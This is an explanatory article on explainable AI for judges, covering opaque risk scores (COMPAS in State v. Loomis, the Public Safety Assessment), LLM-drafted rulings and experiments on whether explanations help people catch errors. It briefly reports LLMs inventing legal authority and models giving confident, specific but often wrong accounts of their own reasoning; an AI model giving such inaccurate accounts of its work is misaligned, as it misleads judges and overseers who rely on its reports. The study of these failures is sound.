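# Explaining an AI output and understanding it: judges, opaque systems and draft rulings

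## What it means to explain an output and to understand it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of complicated software intelligible to the people who use them or are affected by them. It has reached the courts because judges in several countries now receive such outputs. These include scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, recommendations on how to dispose of a case and, more recently, whole draft judgments or orders, with a result and reasons, for a judge to edit and sign. The drafts come from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

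An explanation is information about why a system produced a given output. A person understands the output when she can use that information to predict how the system will behave, notice its errors and decide for herself. An explanation doesn't guarantee this understanding. A judge with forty draft rulings on her desk, each accompanied by a page of clear reasons, may still be unable to pick out the two that are wrong.

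NIST (2021), the US government's standards institute, proposed four principles for explainable AI that separate requirements people tend to conflate. First, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Second, the individual user should be able to understand these explanations. Third, the explanations should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. Fourth, the system should operate only under the conditions its makers designed it for and when its confidence in the result is high enough. A system can easily meet the first requirement and fail the other three.

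### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when its user cannot follow the path from input to output. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency knows how its system works but will not disclose it. The second is lack of training, where the code or formula is available but the user cannot read it. The third is the complexity of machine learning itself. A model with billions of internal numbers, all adjusted automatically during training, does not break down into steps that a judge, or even the model's engineers, could follow.

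Disclosure helps against secrecy, but explanation does little. A company that refuses to publish its formula can at most describe it, and the judge has to take that description on trust. Explanation helps most when the obstacle is a lack of training, since a plain-language account, a course or an expert witness can enable a judge to read a formula that she could not read before. Complexity is harder to overcome because any account short enough for a person to read leaves out nearly everything the model computed. An explanation of a complex model is therefore always a simplification, and it may omit the part that matters for the case.

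*AI's "Black Box" Problem*, an article from the American Society of Comparative Law, argues that secrecy and specialist difficulty pose no new problem for law, because intellectual property law has long combined protection with exceptions, and governments and judges routinely turn to experts on technical questions. The article sees a new problem in systems that are opaque by nature, such as some deep learning methods, unlike a decision tree, which one can trace branch by branch however large it is. This argument seems right for a trial in which the software itself is in dispute, but it is less convincing for everyday use, because nobody calls an expert witness when a draft order appears on a judge's screen. A system that is merely difficult can therefore remain as opaque to her as one that is opaque by nature. With a commercial LLM, she usually faces all three obstacles: the owner keeps the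 internals confidential, the engineers could not trace a given sentence through them anyway, and few judges have the training to follow what the engineers do know.

### How a score, a recommendation and a draft come about

Developers of a risk score start with records of past defendants and what they did afterwards, such as whether they returned to court. They look for characteristics that correlate with the outcome, such as age or earlier convictions, and give each one a weight. The software then adds up the weights that apply to a new defendant and converts the total into a number or a band. A hypothetical scheme might give two points for a missed court date, one for being under 23 and one for a pending charge, so a 21-year-old with one missed court date and no pending charge would score three. The score describes how a group of people with the same points behaved and includes nothing about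 this 21-year-old beyond the items on the list. Some tools use a learned model instead of adding points, so there is no list of points to inspect.

A recommendation system uses the case file to propose granting a request, refusing it or sending it to a judge for a closer look. It first extracts facts from the documents, such as a date, an amount or the presence of a signature, and then applies either rules that people wrote or a pattern it learned from earlier decisions. Errors can enter at both points, and they look alike on the screen. The same "grant" can result from applying the correct rule to a misread date or the wrong rule to a date that was read correctly.

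An LLM drafts a ruling from one long text that contains the request and some or all of the case file. The model computes the probability of each possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A ruling of a few pages takes thousands of these steps, which produce both the result and the reasons. In many systems, the software first fetches statutes, precedents or pages of the file for the model to write from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some also let the model work through intermediate steps or use a calculator before it writes the final text. These additions help, but a date in the draft is still a prediction of what belongs in that place, and a wrong date reads exactly like a correct one. The notorious example of such an error is invented authority, where the model makes up a case, quotation or rule and the draft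 cites it as real.

### Kinds of explanation

The best explanation of a points-based score is its formula. A judge who has the list of items and points can recompute the total by hand and find a clerk's typing mistake. To find out whether the points are any good, she also needs data on how people with each score behaved.

When no such formula fits on a page, developers estimate the weight of each input instead. Two common techniques, LIME and SHAP, approximate the system's behaviour in a single case as a sum, in which each input pushes the output up or down. For a text, the weights are often shown by highlighting words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that both techniques assume a linear structure, in which the contributions simply add up. Many relevant facts do not combine this way. An earlier conviction may weigh heavily in the score of a defendant of 20 and hardly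 at all in that of a defendant of 60, and a list of weights for the younger defendant does not show that the effect depends on age.

An LLM can also produce reasons in ordinary sentences, either as steps before the answer (a chain of thought) or as an account afterwards. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares such reasons with input weights that have been put into words. The two may read alike, even though the weights come from measuring the model's behaviour and the reasons are more text by the model. Readers therefore cannot tell from the prose how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what actually drove the output.

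Citations to the file are more modest. For each fact on which the result rests, the draft gives a page number, perhaps with a quotation, so that the judge knows where to look. The citations contain no information about the model's inner workings.

Legal software, too, can explain by example or by rule. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) uses the case of a driver fined for running a red light. A factual explanation gives a past case with similar facts and the same result. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different result. If the driver had stopped, for example, there would have been no fine. A semi-factual explanation identifies a fact that made no difference, such as the colour of the car. Rules of the form "if ... then ..." state the boundary between the two outcomes, which a reader of examples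 has to infer. Common-law lawyers already argue from examples, and Prajescu and Confalonieri think rules suit civil law systems particularly well.

### Testing for comprehension

A judge understands a system's output to the extent that she can predict the output for a new case, spot an output that is wrong, and say what change in the facts would change it. Defining understanding by these abilities is useful because they can be tested. Asking people whether they found an explanation clear is a poor way to find out whether they understood it.

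In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier (2023) uses "comprehension" more narrowly, to mean "knowing that", and distinguishes it from "enabledness", which means "knowing how" to do or decide something. In Buschmeier's account, users need both to gain agency. A judge with a draft ruling in front of her needs enabledness more urgently, so a definition that covers both suits a court better.

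Researchers have worked most on prediction, under the name of simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) sets out two versions. In forward simulation a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation she sees one case with its output and explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of the case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* writes the counterfactual test down compactly. Let $M$ be the system, $x$ the original input, $y = M(x)$ its output and $e$ the explanation. The experimenters alter the input to $x_{cf}$, for which the system's real answer is $y_{cf} = M(x_{cf})$. A predictor $P$ then guesses that answer twice, without the explanation and with it:

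$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{cf} = P(x, y, x_{cf}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{cf} = P(x, y, e, x_{cf}).$$

The value of the explanation is the gain in accuracy from the first guess to the second. Without the first guess as a baseline, the test would overstate the value of explanations, since people can guess many altered cases correctly without help.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test of this kind with 28 volunteers, who predicted the yes-or-no answers of GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, to general-knowledge questions. Reading the model's explanation raised their mean confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Hong and Roth count this as modest support for explanations and warn that the sample is small. The gain in accuracy reached six percentage points for one type of altered question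 and was slightly negative for another. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is troubling for a court. Some volunteers even dropped a correct guess after reading a plausible detail that had no bearing on the question.

Tests that use AI systems as readers have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that models' accounts of themselves help readers predict the models' behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models specially trained to explain themselves gave confident, specific and often wrong accounts, which helped weak readers but misled strong ones.

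Understanding cannot be defined by prediction alone. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) objects that a person may watch a transparent process and replicate it without understanding it, and cites the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces correct Chinese replies from a rulebook but knows no Chinese. Similarly, a clerk with the points table for a risk score can predict every score perfectly without knowing whether a three is cause for concern. A judge, meanwhile, may be unable to predict what an LLM will write but still see at once that it has got a date wrong, because she knows the law and has the file. For someone who has to sign the ruling, being able to spot such errors matters more than predicting the output, and simulatability does not measure that ability.

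### Explanation and legal justification

When lawyers ask for reasons, they want a justification, meaning legal reasons that support a result, whether or not those reasons produced it. Judges have always been able to reach a result by instinct and find the grounds afterwards, and the ruling stands if those grounds are sound. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) notes that judicial decisions give special weight to reasoning. In the common law tradition, only the *ratio decidendi*, the legal basis for the decision, binds lower courts. Many legal systems also place judges under a duty to state reasons for their decisions. This duty forms part of the right to a fair trial in Europe.

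This duty falls on the judge, and an LLM can make it very easy to meet on paper. A draft may cite the right statute, answer the parties' main arguments and follow the proper form. Such a draft gives a respectable justification for a result that nobody has checked, but it does not explain how the software reached that result.

### A debt claim that is 37 days late

In an invented case, a lender sues on an unpaid debt. The law allows four years from the last payment, which the debtor made on 4 December 2018. The lender filed the claim on 10 January 2023, 37 days after time ran out on 4 December 2022. That deadline fell on a Sunday, but the claim would still be 36 days late under a rule that moves weekend deadlines to Monday. The debtor has pleaded limitation, but in the draft ruling the claim is timely and the lender wins.

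Suppose the software shows the judge the file with the influential words highlighted: "last payment", "four years", "10 January 2023". All of them are relevant, but that should not reassure her, because the highlighting shows at most that these words affected the output, not what the model did with them. The defence depends on the interval between two dates, which no single highlighted word contains. The highlighting may prompt her to find the payment date, but she would then be working out the answer herself.

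Fluent reasons can seem helpful and still leave a judge unable to tell that a draft ruling is wrong. For example, a draft might read, "The limitation period is four years from the last payment; the lender brought the claim within that period; the defence therefore fails." The judge can check the legal rule, which is correct, and the steps of the argument are in the right order. The error is in the second statement, which gives a conclusion without dates and would be worded the same way if it were true.

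Suppose the draft now quotes the account statement, "last payment received 4 December 2018", with its page number, 14, and does the same for the filing stamp. The judge opens page 14, confirms the date, adds four years and sees that the ruling is wrong. She has learned nothing about the model and could not say why it made the mistake, but she caught it because she could compare a statement in the draft with a document that the model did not write.

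She could also test what would change the output by having the software write the draft again with the filing date moved three years later. If the new draft still finds the claim timely, the filing date probably did not affect the finding in the way the draft's reasons describe. One rerun proves little, since an LLM's drafts can vary from run to run, and few judges will have time for more.

Quotations have a serious weakness, though, because they let a judge verify what the draft contains but not find what it leaves out. Suppose instead that page 31 of the file holds a receipt for a further payment on 15 March 2019, which the draft omits. That payment gives the lender until 15 March 2023, so the claim was filed in time. The statement on page 14 dates from January 2019 and was accurate then. A judge who checks page 14 and calculates the deadline from it will throw out a good claim. The draft's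 result happened to be right, but its genuine quotation will have led her to the wrong one. To find the omitted payment, someone has to read the rest of the file, search it for every payment, or listen to the lender's lawyer, who has every motive to mention page 31.

### Why a judge who could check may not

All of this assumes that the judge opens page 14. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or proposed answer on a later judgment, and it can affect even a judge who checks everything. She may check every page of a draft that awards 8,000 euros in damages and settle on 7,000, when without the draft she would have awarded 5,000. Instructions to check more carefully are meant to reduce automation bias and may not reduce anchoring. Over-reliance occurs when a person accepts a wrong recommendation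 in a case she would have decided correctly alone, an outcome that experimenters can count.

In another part of their study, Hong and Roth used AI evaluators in place of people. The evaluators often assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. They assumed this less often when they were given an explanation, by as much as 30 percentage points on one set of questions when the first answer was wrong. Whether an explanation would also make a human judge less attached to a draft is an open question, and a well-written one might just as well make her more attached to it.

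### Four questions for every case

Four questions follow, and they apply to a points table in a bail hearing as much as to a draft judgment.

An explanation of an AI output may cover the formula, the influence of the inputs, the legal grounds or the place in the file, and none of these can substitute for another.

The usefulness of an explanation depends on who receives it and when. An explanation given only to the vendor's engineers, or to the defendant after sentencing, cannot help the judge decide the case.

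Could that person have caught an error with the material and time she had? In the debt case, the highlighting and the fluent reasons were not enough for her to catch one. The quotation was enough until the problem became a missing receipt.

Testing whether an explanation helps judges catch errors requires comparing their decisions with and without it, in cases with known answers. Some of the outputs must be wrong, so that researchers can count how many errors the judges miss. A satisfaction survey doesn't measure this, and neither does the vendor's accuracy figure, which describes only the software.

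## Two risk scores: COMPAS in State v. Loomis and the Public Safety Assessment

Many American criminal courts use risk scores, and two of the best known are COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The company that sells COMPAS keeps the formula secret, while the PSA's formula takes up four pages that anyone can download. Comparing the two is a good way to find out how much a judge gains when a formula is public.

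### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the leading opinion on a secret risk score. Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

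The judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report warned against using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge still mentioned them when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

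Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis argued that this kept him from verifying the information used to sentence him, although due process gave him a right to accurate information. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

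The court rejected the argument. Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including a total of 12 arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. This was a safeguard against false entries, but nobody in the courtroom could have spotted a badly chosen weight or worked out how a false entry had affected the scores. If the true number of arrests had been nine, for example, nobody could have told whether the extra three had raised a risk score from six to eight or left it unchanged.

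The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis contended that the software treated it as a risk factor. The state contended that the software assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court found no due process violation under either account, because it thought that considering gender made the scores more accurate.

The secret formula behind COMPAS may be fairly simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk scores and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a weighted sum. If so, COMPAS is opaque because of secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity, and publishing the weights would let a judge follow the calculation.

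### What a judge can do with a caution

The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing within limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. In addition, any background report with a COMPAS assessment has to carry these limits and five cautions in writing:

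- The maker has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
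- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A judge might read all five cautions and then see that a defendant scored eight for violent reoffending. The caution about trade secrecy gives her no reason to raise or lower the score. The caution about group data applies equally to a score of two. Without a Wisconsin study, the eight could be too high or too low. The caution about minority offenders suggests a direction for some defendants but not the size of the adjustment, and the court said it was in no position to evaluate the research. The cautions give her reason to trust every score somewhat less, but no way to tell which scores are wrong.

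Another passage in the opinion would help a judge more. According to the corrections department, an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even without having committed a violent offence. This connects specific facts to a specific result, so a judge who reads it knows which defendants to examine more closely. The department also expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases, which is useful as permission to disagree but doesn't identify the cases.

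Loomis lost largely because the court found that the trial judge had given COMPAS little or no weight. The judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. That is weak evidence, since a judge influenced by the score without realizing it could sincerely say the same. The precedent is also odd, because the court approved the use of a score partly on the ground that the score had made no difference. The opinion does permit uses that could affect the outcome, such as diverting low-risk offenders from prison or setting the terms of probation.

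Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, because relying on something means depending on it. She took the distinction from a dictionary, and it would be hard to apply to a transcript in which a judge lists the score among several reasons.

In her concurrence, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem in the case. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the history and accuracy of its product, but the court refused it over her dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would also have required trial judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That is sensible, but busy trial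 judges would have to do what the state's highest court had just struggled to do, and a brief from a company that kept its weights secret might not have helped. The opinion cites no test of whether judges who see COMPAS scores, with or without cautions, can tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one.

### Working out a PSA score

Judges see the PSA when they decide whether to release someone before trial and on what conditions. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that Arnold Ventures, a Houston philanthropy, developed the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes the guidance for courts, gives the official formula in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

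The formula uses nine factors:

1. age at the current arrest
2. whether the current offence is violent
3. a charge already pending at the time of the arrest
4. a prior misdemeanor conviction
5. a prior felony conviction
6. a prior violent conviction
7. a failure to appear in court in the past two years
8. a failure to appear more than two years ago
9. a prior sentence to incarceration

Different combinations of these produce a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The failure-to-appear score uses the following points.

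| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of the arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 |

A total of zero points gives a score of 1, one point gives 2, two points give 3, three or four points give 4, five or six points give 5, and seven points give 6.

Take an invented defendant, a man of 30 whom the police arrest for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, an old misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing, 14 months ago. His total is

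$$1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4,$$

and four points give a score of 4.

His lawyer can now test what would change the score. Suppose he missed the hearing because he was in jail. The organisation's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) excludes such absences, so his total drops to two points and his score to 3. If the missed hearing was 25 months ago instead of 14, he loses a point but keeps his 4, because three and four points convert to the same score. A judge can use the table to see at once whether an error in the record changes the score, which Loomis's judge could not do.

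Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) strictly prohibits the staff who prepare the scores from doing this sum by hand, to avoid human error, and requires an automated system. It also requires courts to show the person's result on each of the nine factors in the report, so a judge or defence lawyer has everything she needs to check the system's calculation.

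The entries are harder to check because their definitions vary by jurisdiction. The manual lets each jurisdiction decide whether a case ends with the guilty plea or with the sentence. A 40-year-old woman who has pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and is awaiting sentencing, with nothing else on her record, would therefore be recorded as having a prior conviction in one county but a pending charge in another. Either entry adds one point on the failure-to-appear scale. On the scale for a new arrest, the conviction adds one point and the pending charge adds three, which convert to a score of 2 in the first county and 3 in the second.

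### What the arithmetic leaves unknown

Even with the formula, the judge in the shoplifting case does not know how many people who score a 4 miss their hearings. Under European law, too, a formula alone does not count as an explanation. The judge would need figures like these, which are for an invented county that has released 1,000 people.

| Score | People released | Missed a hearing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
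| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 3 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 4 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 5 | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| 6 | 80 | 36 | 45% |

Here 105 of the 150 people who scored 4 came to all their hearings. More than half of those who scored 6 did too, so a judge who reads "6 out of 6" as "will not turn up" would be wrong more than half the time.

The number of errors depends on the score at which the county starts close supervision. If it starts at 5, it supervises 200 people, 122 of whom would have come to court anyway, and leaves out 145 who miss a hearing. If it starts at 4, it leaves out only 100 who miss a hearing, but supervises 227 who would have come anyway. Calculation can't determine which policy is better, because that depends on how bad the court thinks an unnecessary restriction is compared with a missed hearing.

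Researchers usually summarise predictive accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed a hearing has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73 (Desmarais and colleagues, 2021, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). Such tools rank people better than chance but still put many pairs in the wrong order.

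The invented county has an AUC of 0.67, within that range. If everyone in it had been half as likely to miss a hearing, the AUC would have dropped only to 0.65, but a score of 4 would have meant a 15 percent chance of missing a hearing instead of 30 percent. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and what happens, is more useful to a judge than AUC. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report measures of calibration.

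Local studies can supply the missing rates, within limits. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, Severson and Ferguson examined 22,387 cases and found a correlation of 0.25, weak by the usual labels, between the failure-to-appear score and actual failures to appear. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) found moderate evidence overall that the scores track outcomes there. It also found weak evidence that the steps on the failure-to-appear scale are uneven, so the difference in risk between a 3 and a 4 may not match that between a 4 and a 5. Official best practice is to validate the PSA locally before using it, but a county that cannot do so may wait until after the first year, which leaves its judges without local rates for that year.

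Only people whom a judge has released can miss a hearing, and this distorts the evidence about a risk score. Greiner and colleagues explain that if the score works and judges respond by detaining the riskiest people, the high-risk people who are released will be comparatively safe, and the score will look worse than it is. A judge's own experience has the same gap, because she learns which of the people she released failed to appear but never which of the people she jailed would have come.

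Each jurisdiction also chooses its own cut-offs. Before it adopts the PSA, it has to draw up a matrix that matches scores to release conditions, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. Until April 2023, the top category of Bernalillo County's matrix was labeled "Detain/Max Conditions", and almost 18 percent of the cases that Severson and Ferguson studied fell into it. The county's courts then renamed it "PML 4", the highest level of pretrial monitoring, because they had never intended the tool to recommend detention. The scores and the supervision stayed the same, but a judge whose defendant scored 6 on both scales now saw a monitoring level instead of a suggestion to detain.

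### The trial in Dane County

Imai and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing the PSA changes a judge's decisions, in what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised field trial on the question. The trial covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. According to Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a single judge took part and saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases.

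According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the trial and its later re-analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), decisions followed the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of the cases in which it appeared. Yet cases with and without the PSA did not differ significantly in how often decisions were too lenient towards people who went on to offend or too harsh towards people who would not have. This held across gender and race.

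A judge who never saw the score would still agree with it much of the time, since both start from the charge and the criminal record. The 70 percent agreement rate therefore doesn't measure the score's influence. To estimate that influence, one has to compare the rate with how often the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in the odd-numbered cases, where it was hidden.

The judge in these cases chose between release on a signature, a small cash bond and a large one. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that always following the PSA-based recommendation would have led to more mistakes than the judge made alone, particularly more unnecessary cash bail. This finding may reflect the local matrix as much as the score. Greiner and colleagues stress that the PSA provides only scores, which the local framework turns into recommendations. A higher threshold would have produced fewer unnecessary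 recommendations for cash bail from the same scores. By 2022, official best practice was to keep financial conditions out of the matrix.

### Three readings of a modest effect

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them. Laboratory studies suggest the same. In one, participants changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7 percent of cases. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that judges do not over-rely on scores, which seems fair for these tools, but it does not show that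 judges understand them. A score might change little because judges did not understand it, distrusted it, or already knew what was in it.

The PSA may have given the judge in Dane County no new information, since its nine factors come from records that a judge can usually read for herself. But judges do not always assess risk accurately from the record. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48 percent. Those predictions came from a machine-learning model more elaborate than a points table like the PSA's, so the finding cannot settle whether the PSA gave the judge new information.

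Some overrides may show that a judge understands a risk score, though frequent overrides look like distrust. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. A judge who knows what a score leaves out and corrects for it has understood it well. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A count of overrides does not distinguish between these groups. Some overrides may also reflect bias, since Stevenson and Doleac found that departures from the Virginia tool's advice meant longer sentences for Black defendants.

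The design of a trial can also hide an effect. Raji and Liu argue that people prefer to decide by a consistent routine, so a judge who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it in all of them. In the simplest version of their model, the judge follows a recommendation against her own inclination only if the share of past cases with a score is above some threshold $\tau$:

$$J_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{i}\sum_{m=1}^{i} Z_m > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

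Here $Z_m$ is 1 if the judge saw the score in case $m$ and 0 if she did not, and $J_{i+1}$ is the probability that she follows the score in the next case. In a trial like Dane County's, she sees the score in about half of the cases. With a threshold of 0.6, she would ignore the score after the first few cases and for the rest of the trial. Once the county showed it all the time, she would follow it in nearly every case. Her understanding of the score would be the same throughout. Raji and Liu also model a judge who stops responding after too many high-risk warnings and one who loses trust after seeing the tool make mistakes. These are hypotheses from psychology and economics, and nobody has shown that the judge in Dane County behaved in any of these ways.

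Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe no study that asked judges what failure rate they attach to a given score, although that would be the most direct test of comprehension. In a study with mock cases, a judge could first record her decision and her own estimate of the risk, then see the score, say what share of people with that score miss a hearing, and decide again. If her first estimate matched the rate behind the score, she already knew the risk. If she gets the rate badly wrong, she has not understood the score. If she gets it right and still doesn't change her decision, she either distrusts the score or has a reason to depart from it, and the researchers can ask her which. They could also plant a mistake, such as a missed hearing recorded for a week the defendant spent in jail, to see whether she uses the public formula to check the score.

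## Experiments on explanations: feeling informed and catching errors

People who receive an explanation usually feel better informed. Several experiments have measured whether they also understand more, and a few whether they catch more errors. One of the newest studies, *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), presents a reading tool for people without legal training who need to understand a Chinese court judgment. The user uploads the judgment, and an LLM turns it into a summary, a timeline, a graph that connects the evidence to the ruling, and a table of which evidence the court accepted and why. An icon beside each item opens the judgment at the source paragraph.

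### Faster reading, with nothing wrong to find

Sixteen people tested JudgmentLens. Each read two theft judgments of 14 pages, one as an ordinary PDF and one in the tool. The researchers varied the order and which judgment appeared in which format. For each judgment, participants answered five questions about the outcome, the disputed issues, the evidence, the deadlines and the next steps. They then rated their workload and their own understanding.

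| Average | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on the questions (0 to 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

Only the first three differences are statistically reliable. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fourth runs from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 2.24, so the tool may well have improved comprehension. If the true gain is about one point, a study with 16 people will usually fail to detect it. A court that only asked these readers how well they understood would have recorded a clear success, but testing them would have left it unsure whether the tool improved comprehension.

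The participants also had little opportunity to catch errors. Chen and colleagues had checked the facts, rulings and linked passages against the judgments beforehand, and they acknowledge that they did not systematically expose anyone to known AI mistakes. The tool's chatbot also shows an "AI Confidence" label, which describes how well the source passages support an answer. A reader could easily mistake it for the probability that the answer is correct, and so trust a wrong answer.

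Afterwards the same people read a third judgment as a PDF with the help of DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot. This part used a different case and always came last, so its scores cannot be compared with the others. In an interview, one participant said they could not have asked anything useful without first reading similar cases: "I would have been like a headless fly." A judge has the training these readers lacked, but she will still ask a chatbot about a second payment receipt only if she suspects there is one.

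Highlighting can save time too. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 students from nine American law schools three complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, with questions about each. They randomly assigned students to work alone, with a one-sentence AI summary, with AI highlighting or with both. Students who worked alone took just over 22 minutes on average, while those with only the highlighting took under 16, about 30 percent less. The summary saved no time, and students with both seem to have been slower than those with only the highlighting, though that difference is less certain. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in every group.

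The highlighting was originally meant to explain the model's summary, with darker shading on words that had more influence on the model as it wrote. Yet it saved the most time for students who never saw that summary, and the researchers could not establish why. They used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready for publication, which was true of 58 out of 100. The experiment therefore provides considerable evidence about how fast students work with good outputs, but it did not test whether they would notice a bad one.

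### A visible formula and an unusual apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed people errors to test whether they would catch them. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which used either two features or eight. The two-feature formula added \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot, so it was about as easy to follow as the PSA's table of points.

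Let $m$ be the model's prediction, $u_m$ a participant's guess at that prediction, and $u_a$ her own estimate of the price. The researchers measured two distances:

$$|m - u_m| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |m - u_a|.$$

The first is small if she can predict the model's output. The second measures how far she departs from that output, which she should do when the model is badly wrong.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Near the end, participants were shown an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added \$700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In these experiments, being able to predict a system, the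 most common test of understanding, went along with being worse at correcting its mistakes.

In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices on their own before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula again made people worse at correcting the price when they saw no warning, but there was no significant difference when they did.

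Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula drew attention away from the apartment. They also suspect anchoring, because in the first two experiments people gave their own estimate right after guessing the model's, and those who knew the formula had guessed higher. The effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out that guess, so anchoring on it cannot be the whole explanation.

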